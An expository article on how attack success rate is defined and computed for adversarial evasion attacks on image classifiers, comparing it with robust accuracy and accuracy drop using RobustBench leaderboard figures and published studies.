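# Attack success rate as a measure of adversarial evasion: the exclusion of initially misclassified samples and what the number can hide

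## What attack success rate counts and what it leaves out

Attack success rate (ASR) measures how often an adversary can make a machine learning model fail. For a classifier, which assigns each input to one of several classes, ASR is usually the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack that the model misclassifies afterwards. This calculation excludes inputs that the model already misclassified. Researchers use ASR to compare attacks, test defences and rank models by robustness.

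Excluding initially misclassified samples makes the denominator depend on the model under test. If one model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and another classifies 600 correctly, an ASR of 50% means 450 new errors for the first model and 300 for the second. Papers also define ASR differently. Some divide by the total number of inputs, and some count any change in the model's answer as a success.

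### Evasion attacks, budgets and goals

In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an input to a trained model so that the model's output changes. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In the standard example, a person still sees the original object in the altered picture, but the classifier puts it in a different class. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. Early adversarial examples fooled linear spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to produce them against neural networks.

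An attacker who may change the input without limit can swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, so evaluations impose a perturbation budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual budget as a maximum distance between the original and altered inputs, under a chosen distance measure. For images, a common budget limits the change in any single pixel. In one set of tests, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) let each pixel value change by at most 10, on images whose largest value averaged about 250. A success rate means little without the budget. In some fields, the change need not be small. Disguised malware, for example, can look completely different from the original as long as it still does its damage.

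Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the class the attacker chose in advance. If the model labels an altered image of a dog "wolf", an untargeted attack has succeeded, but a targeted attack aiming for "toaster" has failed. Carlini and colleagues also mention goals that run in only one direction. A malware author wants the detector to pass a malicious program as harmless, and has no interest in getting a harmless program flagged.

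### Four counts

The arithmetic is simplest for untargeted attacks. The model classifies $N$ test samples with known true labels, before and after the attack. Each sample then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model classified it correctly each time.

| | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | $a$ | $b$ (flips) |
| **Wrong before** | $c$ (recoveries) | $d$ |

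Recoveries happen because a change to the input can accidentally turn a wrong answer into the right one, even though the attacker presumably has no wish to correct the model.

All the usual measures can be calculated from these four counts. Suppose $N$ = 1,000, with $a$ = 450, $b$ = 450, $c$ = 20 and $d$ = 80. The last column of the table below gives the values for the same model when the attack has no effect, so 900 samples stay correctly classified and 100 stay misclassified.

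| Measure | Formula | Example | Attack that does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | $(a+b)/N$ | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy under attack | $(a+c)/N$ | 47% | 90% |
| Error under attack | $(b+d)/N$ | 53% | 10% |
| Attack success rate | $b/(a+b)$ | 50% | 0% |
| All-sample success rate | $b/N$ | 45% | 0% |
| Accuracy drop | $(b-c)/N$ | 43 points | 0 points |
| Relative accuracy drop | $(b-c)/(a+b)$ | 47.8% | 0% |

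The same attack on the same model can yield 43, 45, 47.8, 50 or 53, and a paper could report any of these figures as the attack's strength.

The simplest argument for excluding initially misclassified samples is that an attack that does nothing should score zero, but error under attack gives it 10% (last column). *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that answer questions about sound and video, defines ASR on originally correct answers so that it measures failures the attack caused, "rather than being inflated by baseline model errors". By contrast, *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), on systems that recognise a transmitter by the quirks of its signal, uses "success rate" to mean error under attack, the share of all test signals that end up with a wrong label. On a model with 60% clean accuracy, that rate is 40%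 before any attack. The paper's targeted formula likewise counts all signals that end up with the target label, regardless of the label they started with.

The same problem affects another common measure of robustness, the average size of the smallest change that makes the model err, which Carlini and colleagues list among the standard definitions. A sample the model already gets wrong needs no change, so it counts as zero in the average. These zeros make an inaccurate model look fragile even though no attacker caused the errors.

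But the exclusion leaves $d$ out of the formula for ASR, so a model can misclassify any number of samples without changing its ASR. If $a$ = 50, $b$ = 50, $c$ = 0 and $d$ = 900, the ASR is 50%, as in the table, but the model is right on 5% of the samples under attack instead of 47%. In the extreme case, a classifier that always answers "cat" has a clean accuracy of 10% on ten equally common classes, yet it gets the best possible ASR, zero, because no attack can change its answer.

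### When the measures agree

ASR and the relative accuracy drop share a denominator, and subtracting one from the other leaves only the recoveries:

$$\frac{b}{a+b} - \frac{b-c}{a+b} = \frac{c}{a+b}$$

In the example this is 20/900, or 2.2 points. The relative drop can be computed from clean accuracy and accuracy under attack alone, but computing the ASR from them also requires knowing or assuming $c$. The same is true of computing accuracy under attack from clean accuracy and the ASR, since it equals clean accuracy × (1 − ASR) + $c/N$. In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.47.

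If there are no recoveries, the last term is zero and accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy × (1 − ASR). One way to guarantee this is to attack only the samples the model initially gets right and count the rest as errors. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) does this in a study of how image size affects vulnerability. It restricts ASR to initially correct samples to separate the effect of the attack from existing errors, and it states the product formula as an identity. The formula holds in this set-up because initially misclassified samples are never attacked and so cannot recover.

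Robust accuracy is the share of samples a model would still classify correctly against a perfect attacker, one who finds any perturbation within the budget that causes an error. The attacker can also leave a sample unchanged, so samples the model initially misclassifies count as failures. Researchers usually can't compute robust accuracy exactly, so they estimate it by running actual attacks. When an attack fails on a sample, a better one might succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and measured ASR is a lower bound on what a perfect attacker would achieve.

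When $c$ = 0, the choice among these measures does not affect how attacks rank on a fixed model and a fixed set of samples. The number of samples the model gets right before any attack, $a+b$, is fixed, and so is the number it gets wrong, $d$. The results therefore depend only on $b$, the number of samples the attack flips. ASR, the all-sample success rate, error under attack and both versions of the accuracy drop all rise with $b$, and accuracy under attack falls with it.

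Because of recoveries, ASR and the drop in accuracy can rank two attacks differently. Suppose a rival attack on the same model flips 445 samples and recovers only 5. Its ASR is 49.4%, slightly below the original attack's 50%, but it lowers accuracy by 44 points against 43. The number of recoveries depends partly on the attack's objective. An attack that pushes the input away from its true label should not normally produce any. An attack that pushes away from the model's current prediction often moves a misclassified input toward its true label. *MiniFool* (2025) gives a clear example with handwritten digits. The model labelled an image of a 9 as an 8 with almost 99% confidence, and after an attack aimed only at moving it away from the label 8, the model classified it correctly with a score of 83%. About 80% of the initially misclassified images were corrected in the same way.

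Changing the model can break the agreement even with no recoveries. Suppose that, on the same 1,000 images, model A has a clean accuracy of 90% and an ASR of 50%, while model B has 60% and 30%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Flips | 450 | 180 |
| Right after the attack | 450 | 420 |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 30% |
| Accuracy drop | 45 points | 18 points |

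B is much more robust than A by both ASR and accuracy drop. But A gives more right answers both with and without an attack, so it is hard to see why anyone choosing between the two would take B. ASR measures only how much of a model's initial performance an attacker can destroy. That may be the right measure for a researcher studying why networks are vulnerable, but not for somebody buying a classifier.

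The two ASRs are also computed on different images. If A correctly classifies all 600 images that B does, plus 300 harder ones, the attack could flip 180 of the shared 600 on each model and 270 of the 300 that only A got right. The models would then be equally robust on the shared images, and A's higher ASR would come entirely from the harder images, which B's ASR excludes. How often this happens with real models is an empirical question. *MiniFool* gives some reason to think that hard images are more fragile. Among roughly 200 misclassified and 200 correctly classified digits, the model's confidence in its original answer fell much faster under attack for the misclassified ones. This is one small experiment on digits, and it concerns images the model got wrong, so it is only suggestive about images the model barely got right. It is still a reason not to treat the excluded samples as a random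 slice of the test set.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Behind the competing formulas lies a disagreement about what an adversarial example is. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by asking what one compares the model's answer on the altered input with. There are three candidates:

- **Prediction change:** the model's own answer on the original input. The attack succeeds if the answer changes.
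- **Corrupted instance:** the true label of the original input. The attack succeeds if the model fails to give that label.
- **Error region:** the true label of the altered input. The attack succeeds if the model is wrong about what the input has now become.

The three definitions agree when the model classifies the original input correctly and the alteration doesn't change the true label. Initially misclassified samples fail the first condition, and each definition handles them differently.

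Under prediction change, an initially misclassified sample counts as a success if the attacker changes its label to any other. This includes both recoveries and moves from one wrong class to another, which stay inside cell $d$. If 50 of the 80 samples in $d$ switch from one wrong label to another, the prediction-change rate in the running example is (450 + 20 + 50)/1,000, or 52%. For *MiniFool*'s misclassified digits, most of the counted successes would be corrections.

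Under the corrupted-instance definition, a sample counts as a success whenever the model is wrong after the perturbation, even if it was already wrong before. This gives $(b+d)/N$, the 53% in the earlier table. The error-region definition gives the same number whenever the perturbation does not change the true label. With a perturbation budget of zero, the prediction-change definition gives a risk of zero, while the other two give the model's ordinary error rate.

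None of the three excludes initially misclassified samples. The usual form of ASR takes the corrupted-instance definition and adds the requirement that the model classified the original sample correctly.

Diochnos and colleagues argue for error region as the default because it is the only one of the three that guarantees a genuine mistake. In their toy problem, inputs are strings of bits, and the true rule outputs yes only if every bit on a certain list is 1. A learning algorithm produces a rule of the same kind with its own list. Suppose the true list has four bits, and the learned list has those four plus 36 superfluous ones. The learned rule almost always outputs no, which is correct about 94% of the time. An attacker must switch about 20 bits on average to change that output, so the rule looks very robust by prediction change and nearly as robust by corrupted instance. But the attacker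 can make the true answer yes by switching on whichever of the four relevant bits are still 0, about two on average. The learned rule still outputs no, which is now wrong.

Error region is hard to use in practice because it requires a true label for every altered input. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, note that such labels are usually missing, and they use corrupted instance instead. They also reject prediction change as a measure of a whole network's robustness, because a trivial network that always gives the same incorrect answer, much like the "cat" classifier above, would count as robust. Restricting the count to initially correct samples does not expose this failure, which shows up only in a measure that includes the model's own errors.

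Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the three definitions are nearly equivalent for good classifiers and small perturbations. If the true labels don't change, the prediction-change rate and the corrupted-instance rate count initially correct samples the same way, so they can differ only over the initially misclassified samples, $c$ and $d$. The gap between them therefore cannot exceed the clean error rate. It is at most two percentage points for a model that is 98% accurate, which would change few conclusions, but could be as much as 40 points for a model that is 60% accurate.

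### Ordinary error and adversarial error

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) goes further than the three definitions by including the starting condition in its definition of an adversarial perturbation. It compares the model with a reference classifier, which for images would be human vision. A perturbation is adversarial only if the model and the reference agree on the original input and the perturbation changes the model's answer but not the reference's. If the two disagree on the original input, the paper says, this "should be treated as a standard classification error rather than adversarial error".

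Suggala and colleagues average over all points, so the corresponding rate is not ASR. Their adversarial risk is the mean, across the whole data set, of the loss after the attack minus the loss before it, where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A flip contributes +1 and a recovery −1. A sample that is wrong both times contributes nothing but remains in the denominator. For a given attack this gives $(b-c)/N$, which is the accuracy drop, 43% in the running example. They then assume an optimal attacker, who would leave an input unchanged rather than correct the model's answer. The 20 recoveries therefore no longer count, and the risk becomes $b/N$, or 45%.

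The advantage of dividing by all samples is that the two kinds of error can be added. With 10% ordinary error and 45% adversarial error, the model is wrong on 55% of samples under the optimal attack. An ASR of 50% cannot be added to an error rate of 10%, because the two are fractions of different totals. Suggala and colleagues need the sum because they study training that minimises a weighted combination of the two risks. They prove that if the reference is the best possible classifier, such training also leads to a best possible classifier, and they conclude that the much-discussed conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from loose definitions. The disadvantage is that low accuracy caps adversarial risk. A model that is right on 10% of its inputs cannot have an adversarial risk above 10%, even if an attacker can flip every correct prediction.

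Papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified input. Carlini and colleagues noted in a 2019 footnote that papers often require this, but that some require only that the attack change the model's answer. Diochnos and colleagues had already catalogued the variants. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, a paper by Zou, Wang and colleagues for the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations, calls it a simple but overlooked fact that adversarial examples "are only defined on correctly classified (natural) examples". That is too strong as a description of the field. The paper's own findings are also slightly at odds with leaving misclassified samples aside. It reports that in adversarial training, where a model learns from attacked inputs, the examples the model misclassifies have a significant effect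 on its final robustness.

### One name for several quantities

The terms are confusing too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used "fooling rate" and "fooling ratio" for the proportion of images whose predicted label changes when the same fixed perturbation is added to all of them. They measured it on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, whether or not the network had classified each one correctly beforehand, so the rate counts prediction changes over all samples. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) uses the term the same way and reports a separate targeted success rate, since an attack can change the original label without producing the intended one. *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a study of particle physics classifiers, also uses the term for label changes and reports an average of 0.89 over ten runs on a Higgs boson task.

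*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) also reports a fooling rate of 69.1% for a simulated four-reflector attack on one radar classifier. The attack places metal reflectors on and near a vehicle so that a radar system misidentifies it. But the paper states the attacker's aim as any answer other than the vehicle's true label, which is the corrupted-instance condition rather than a change of answer. The 69.1% and the 0.89 from particle physics may therefore not measure the same thing, even though both are called fooling rates.

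Prediction change is also called attack success rate (ASR). In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) choose ASR over robust accuracy because models differ in clean accuracy, and robust accuracy mixes that difference with the robustness they want to measure. This is a sound argument for counting only initially correct samples, but their printed formula gives the expected share of all samples whose predicted label changes, so it includes recoveries and moves between wrong classes. They observe that their ASR equals one minus robust accuracy for a model with 100% test accuracy. At lower test accuracy, clean accuracy still affects their ASR through $c$ and $d$, although they chose the measure to remove that effect.

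Clean accuracy alone is not enough to convert between the share of labels changed and the ASR. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation on a network called VGG-F and found that it changed 48.4% of the labels given by another network, GoogLeNet. Suppose GoogLeNet initially classified 70% of the images correctly. If the changed labels included all of the 30% it got wrong, then only 18.4% of the images went from right to wrong, and the ASR was 26%. If they included none of those, all 48.4% went from right to wrong, and the ASR was 69%. If misclassified photographs change label as easily as the misclassified digits in *MiniFool*, the true ASR would be in the lower part of that range, but confirming this would require separate counts of changed labels for the initially correct and initially misclassified images.

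## RobustBench: ranking image classifiers by robust accuracy or by attack success

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of image classifiers built to resist adversarial examples. It lists each model's clean accuracy and robust accuracy, and ranks by robust accuracy. Its standard evaluation never attacks an image that the model already gets wrong, so an attack can't turn a wrong prediction into a correct one. Readers can therefore calculate a model's attack success rate (ASR) from the two published accuracies, then rank the same models by ASR and compare the rankings.

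### How a model gets its score

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up the RobustBench leaderboard because more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples already existed, and it was often unclear which defences worked and which only made the usual attacks fail. The leaderboard has separate tracks for different datasets and kinds of perturbation. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. On the main CIFAR tracks, the attacker may change every colour value in an image by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, while on ImageNet the limit is 4 steps. Another CIFAR-10 track limits the overall size of the change, measured by ℓ2 distance.

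The remaining tracks have no attacker and measure average accuracy on images degraded by ordinary corruptions such as fog. These tracks corrupt every image, including those the model already misclassifies. The model may classify some of those images correctly after corruption, so the ASR cannot be calculated from the two published figures.

Croce and colleagues restrict which models can enter RobustBench. A model's output must respond to small changes in the input, it must be the same every time for the same input, and the model may not run an optimisation while classifying. Defences that break these rules often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust.

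The standard attack is AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it from four attacks that need no tuning by hand, since poor tuning was a common reason for overestimating robustness. Two use the model's gradients to increase its error step by step, a third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth needs only the model's outputs. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones, so an image counts as right only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, and for all but two, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper had reported. For 13 models, the difference was more than 10 points.

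In an example from the software's documentation, Croce and colleagues run a reduced version of AutoAttack, with two of the four attacks, on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model initially classifies 46 correctly. The first attack runs on those 46 and flips 19, and the second runs on the other 27 and flips one. That leaves 26 of 50 correct, a robust accuracy of 52%. The four initially misclassified images count against the model's robust accuracy although neither attack ran on them. In the notation of the four counts, $a$ = 26, $b$ = 20, $c$ = 0 and $d$ = 4, so the ASR is 20/46, or 43.5%. A simpler attack on the same images had left robust accuracy at 58%.

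Even the full suite can miss failures, so RobustBench also accepts results from other attacks. It ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, which it calls "best known".

### Natural error and boundary error

Robust error, the share of samples a model gets wrong against a perfect attacker, has two parts. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call them natural error and boundary error:

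$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Natural error is the share of samples the model gets wrong with no attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary, where its answer changes, for the attacker to push them across. With $c$ = 0, these are $d/N$ and $b/N$. Boundary error is therefore the all-sample success rate of a perfect attacker, which Suggala and colleagues call adversarial risk. Dividing it by clean accuracy gives the ASR:

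$$\text{ASR} = \frac{R_{\text{bdy}}}{1 - R_{\text{nat}}} = 1 - \frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

The classifier that always answers "cat" has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero, like its ASR. Ranked by ASR, it would come first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. By robust accuracy, at 10%, it would come 94th out of 100, ahead of six current entries that score below 10%. (RobustBench's rules would keep it out, because its output does not respond to the input at all.)

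Robust accuracy can also favour a constant classifier, as Zhang and colleagues show with a toy problem. The inputs are points on a line divided into strips as wide as the perturbation budget, and the true label alternates from one strip to the next. A perfect classifier has a natural error of zero, but its robust error is 100% because the attacker can push every point into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is wrong on half the points and stays right on the other half under attack, so its robust error is 50%.

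This result depends on scoring the model against the original point's label, even though the attack changes the true label. Under the error-region definition, the perfect classifier would never be wrong, and the constant one would be wrong on every point, because the attacker could always reach a negative strip. The toy problem shows how much robust accuracy depends on the true label staying the same, but it is not a serious objection to RobustBench's rankings, because RobustBench uses budgets small enough that the true label should not change.

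Zhang and colleagues use the split to design the training method TRADES. One part of its objective rewards correct predictions, and the other penalises differences between the model's predictions on the original and altered inputs. In the toy problem, the trained classifier approaches the constant classifier as the weight on the second part grows. Low ASR is a poor training goal by itself for the same reason.

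### One result and its correction

One of the highest-scoring CIFAR-10 entries is a large network (WideResNet-94-16) with an added component called MeanSparse. Its clean accuracy is 93.60%, which AutoAttack reduces to 75.28%. The model initially classifies 9,360 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and AutoAttack makes it misclassify 1,832 of those, for an ASR of 19.6%.

Later attacks adapted to the MeanSparse component, also listed on RobustBench, cut robust accuracy to 73.10%, which means 2,050 flips and an ASR of 21.9%. The same network without MeanSparse has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ASR of 21.3%. The component was a clear improvement by the AutoAttack figures, but on the best known results it makes the network slightly worse on all three measures. Another MeanSparse entry on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100 also fell below their original networks under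 stronger attacks.

Switching from robust accuracy to ASR would not have exposed the problem. The two networks have almost the same clean accuracy, so their ranking is the same under either measure, before and after the correction.

### When the order reverses

The measures can rank models differently when clean accuracies differ more, as the earlier comparison of models A and B showed. This can happen with a smaller gap than in that comparison. If A has a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 57%, and B has 80% and 52%, A is still better on both accuracies but has the higher ASR, 40% against 35%.

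This is the only way a reversal can happen. Write $C$ for clean accuracy and $R$ for robust accuracy. If A has the higher robust accuracy and also the higher ASR, then

$$1 < \frac{R_A}{R_B} < \frac{C_A}{C_B}$$

If model A has higher robust accuracy than model B but also a higher attack success rate (ASR), A's lead in clean accuracy must be proportionally larger than its lead in robust accuracy. So whenever two models swap places under ASR, the one that moves ahead has both lower clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy.

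The leaderboard has many such pairs. The table gives some from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards and the RobustBench documentation. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, then ASR.

| Track | Higher robust accuracy | Lower robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.19%, 69.71%, **26.8%** | 88.74%, 66.10%, **25.5%** |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.23%, 66.56%, **27.8%** | 44.73%, 32.64%, **27.0%** |
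| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 95.74%, 82.32%, **14.0%** | 92.41%, 80.42%, **13.0%** |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.21%, 38.72%, **54.6%** | 56.87%, 28.50%, **49.9%** |
| ImageNet | 81.48%, 58.50%, **28.2%** | 78.02%, 58.48%, **25.0%** |

The CIFAR-100 pair is worth working through. The stronger model combines several networks by a method called Adaptive Smoothing, and the weaker one is a small network trained with a million extra synthetic images. These are the counts for 10,000 test images:

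| | Adaptive Smoothing | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | 1,479 | 4,313 |
| Flips | 4,649 | 2,837 |
| Right after the attack | 3,872 | 2,850 |
| Attack success rate | 54.6% | 49.9% |

The attacker flips far more of the first model's answers, partly because that model starts with 2,834 more correct answers. It still ends up with 1,022 more correct answers than the small network. Ranking by ASR would move the first model from 6th to 31st out of 38 and the small network from 31st to 10th.

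The contrast is even greater in the second CIFAR-10 pair. The model on the right is a five-layer network that ranks 92nd by robust accuracy but would rank 11th by ASR. It classifies fewer images correctly without an attack than the other model does under attack. Its designers can prove a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, which puts its true ASR between 27.0% and 27.9%, so a weak attack doesn't explain the low ASR. The network is hard to attack on the images it classifies correctly, but it classifies relatively few of them correctly to begin with.

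Ranking by attack success rate instead of robust accuracy changes the order more when clean accuracy varies more widely. Among the top ten CIFAR-10 models, clean accuracy ranges from 92.2% to 95.2%, and 4 of the 45 pairs change order, though the top five models keep their ranks. Among the top ten CIFAR-100 models, it ranges from 63.6% to 85.2%, and 15 of the 45 pairs change order.

Some of the largest falls in rank involve models that combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Suppose a robust classifier gets 60 of 100 images right and keeps 30 of them right under attack, for an ASR of 50%. Adding an ordinary classifier lets the model get 20 more images right, but the attacker can flip all 20. The combination gets 80 right before the attack and 30 after it, so its ASR rises to 62.5% even though its clean accuracy has improved and its robust accuracy has not changed.

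MixedNUTS, the third-ranked CIFAR-100 model, is probably close to this case. Its robust part appears to be the first-ranked model, which has the same architecture and was trained on the same amount of synthetic data. Compared with the first-ranked model, MixedNUTS classifies 786 more images per 10,000 correctly without an attack and 86 fewer under attack. Its ASR is 49.7%, while the first-ranked model's is 43.3%.

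### Separating robustness from accuracy

The case for ASR is that robust accuracy combines errors on clean images with errors caused by the attack, which makes it harder to compare how well attacks work. Djilani and colleagues wanted to make that comparison across different defences on ImageNet, and their models varied widely in clean accuracy. On RobustBench, one of these models, the large network Swin-L, has a clean accuracy of 78.92% and a robust accuracy of 59.56%. Another, a much smaller ResNet-18, has 52.92% and 25.32%. Their robust accuracies differ by 34.2 points, of which 26.0 come from the difference in clean accuracy and only 8.2 from the difference in boundary error.

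Boundary error understates the difference in fragility between the two models, because the ResNet-18 classifies fewer images correctly before the attack. The attacker flips 52.2% of the ResNet-18's correct answers and 24.5% of Swin-L's. These percentages are more informative than boundary error for someone comparing training methods or attacks.

Djilani and colleagues probably counted only the images the model initially got right, as their argument requires. Their printed formula instead counts changed predictions over all images. For the ResNet-18, that formula would give an AutoAttack success rate of about 27.6% if AutoAttack left the initially misclassified images alone, as it does in RobustBench, but they report 50.53%.

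Others use ASR for a figure that still depends on clean accuracy. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) divide by all samples and describe the result as the same information as robust accuracy, seen from the attacker's side. They report an ASR of 100% on a CIFAR-10 model with a test accuracy of 87%, but an attack can turn at most 87% of all the images from right to wrong. So they either counted the initially misclassified images as successes or left them out of the denominator.

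They mainly object to what counts as a success, arguing that AutoAttack's changes at RobustBench's CIFAR-10 budget are unrealistically easy to detect. When they count only attacks that get past a simple detector, success rates on that model fall from 100% to 0.33% for AutoAttack and from 100% to 47% for DeepFool, an older attack. This is a good reason to doubt that the leaderboard's budget matches a practical threat, but it applies equally to robust accuracy and ASR.

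The reply to Djilani and colleagues is that the people who use a classifier bear both kinds of error. If an attacker targets a share $p$ of the inputs, chosen at random, the model's overall accuracy is

$$(1-p)\,C + p\,R$$

In every reversal, the model with the higher ASR also has higher $C$ and $R$, so it gives more correct answers at any value of $p$. Someone choosing a model to deploy has no reason to prefer the one with the lower ASR unless some errors are worse than others.

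An error caused by an attacker might be more harmful than an ordinary one. If every input in the worked CIFAR-100 example is attacked, the small network becomes the better choice when an attacker-caused error is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as an ordinary one. But treating attacker-caused errors as worse is hard to justify for untargeted attacks, because an attacker who wants the model to misclassify an image gets the same result if the model does so unaided. It is easier to justify for targeted attacks, where an ordinary error will rarely produce the label the attacker wants, but RobustBench does not measure those.

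Djilani and colleagues' own experiments give another reason to look at flips separately. The ImageNet version of MixedNUTS came second among the models they tested against AutoAttack, but against several weaker attacks it did worse than models with much simpler defences. They suspect that its ordinary component causes this, because many such attacks start from similar ordinary networks. If so, even a poorly equipped attacker can flip the extra right answers that a combined model gives, though those answers still have value when there is no attack.

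Readers can calculate ASR from the clean and robust accuracy that RobustBench publishes, but they could not recover either accuracy from ASR alone. This seems to me the best practical argument for RobustBench's format.

### The accuracy that defended models give up

Neither measure shows how accurate the model might have been without its defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) tries to estimate the difference for all 186 defended models on four RobustBench tracks by subtracting the clean accuracy of an undefended ("vanilla") reference model from that of the defended one. The result depends heavily on the reference, so Bunzel uses several, including the best and the median undefended models on public leaderboards, the best one available by the year the defended model came out, and an undefended model with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average differences in percentage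 points.

| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best undefended model | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The matched comparison gives a better estimate of the accuracy lost to the defence itself, because the best undefended models often have better architectures or far more training data. It is still approximate, because 94 of Bunzel's 184 matches use a related architecture rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks from 17.5 points to 14.0. The reference accuracies also come from published papers and model collections with different training recipes, so some of the remaining gap may not be due to the defence.

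VanillaBench's claims about individual models need some care. One figure caption lists every defended CIFAR-10 model as below 64% clean accuracy, which contradicts the paper's average of 87.49%. Bunzel also names a MeanSparse model as the most robust on each of the four tracks, because he uses AutoAttack results where RobustBench now lists lower ones. None of these four models ranks first on the best known results. These problems do not affect the gaps in the table, which depend only on clean accuracy.

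The extremes on the main CIFAR-10 track show how little ASR reflects lost clean accuracy. The five-layer network has the largest gap in clean accuracy to the best undefended model, 54.77 points, yet it would rank 11th by ASR. The smallest gap is 4.27 points. Bunzel attributes it to MixedNUTS, but by RobustBench's figures it belongs to the Adaptive Smoothing entry, which has a clean accuracy of 95.23% against 95.19% for MixedNUTS. That entry ranks 8th by robust accuracy but would rank only 19th by ASR, behind the five-layer network.

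RobustBench lists an undefended model on some tracks, but it can be a misleading reference. On ImageNet, it is a ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 76.52%. The top defended model, a much larger network, has 78.62%, so a reader could conclude that the defence doesn't reduce clean accuracy. However, the best undefended model in Bunzel's data reaches 91.0%.

The choice of reference model can also change whether a defence is worth having. The top CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with 94.78% and 0% for RobustBench's undefended model. If all errors are equally bad, the defended model gives more right answers once attackers target more than about 1.5% of inputs. The threshold rises to about 7.3% if the reference is the best undefended model, which has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, assuming its robust accuracy would also be 0%.

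## Thirty-six vision models: attack success compared with accuracy drop

Unlike RobustBench's standard attacks, many tests alter every image, including those the model already gets wrong. Some wrong answers then become right, so the drop in accuracy understates how many right answers became wrong. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on 36 image classifiers. Attack success rates (ASRs) estimated from accuracies alone were about three percentage points too low on average.

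They wanted to know whether more training data makes a model more robust, so they chose models trained on anything from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested them on six categories of image change:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent circles over the image
- semi-transparent patterns of nested polygons
- objects cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
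- ImageNet-C, a ready-made set of photographs degraded by noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion
- ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sketches, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet classes

The changes have no perturbation budget and were not optimised against a particular model. To check that the objects stayed recognisable, Zimmerli and colleagues showed masked pictures to six people, who identified 93% correctly at the highest opacity. Average ASR over the six categories ranged from 10.3% for DINOv2-G, a very large network trained without labels, to about 66% for the much smaller ViT-MAE.

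### Estimating ASR without the original images

For the first four categories, Zimmerli and colleagues had every image before and after the change. They could calculate ASR directly, by the usual definition, which they took from Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. For ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R they worked only with the altered images, so they used accuracy on a similar clean set instead:

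$$\text{ASR} \approx \frac{\text{accuracy on similar clean images} - \text{accuracy on altered images}}{\text{accuracy on similar clean images}}$$

This estimate is the relative accuracy drop, with a substitute for the missing originals. To test it, they calculated the estimate and the true ASR for 684 model-attack pairs, covering 36 models and 19 attacks for which they had the originals. (Their results tables list only 18 such attacks.) The estimate was too low by 3.09 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93 points.

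They attribute the error to initially misclassified images that became correct. This fits the identity from the first section, in which ASR exceeds the relative accuracy drop by the recoveries, $c/(a+b)$. If both are measured on the same images, the relative accuracy drop can underestimate ASR but never overestimate it. A gap of 3.09 points means about three recoveries for every 100 initially correct images. The 36 models have an average clean accuracy of about 78%, so on 10,000 images a typical model would get 2,200 wrong at first and recover about 240 of them, or one in nine.

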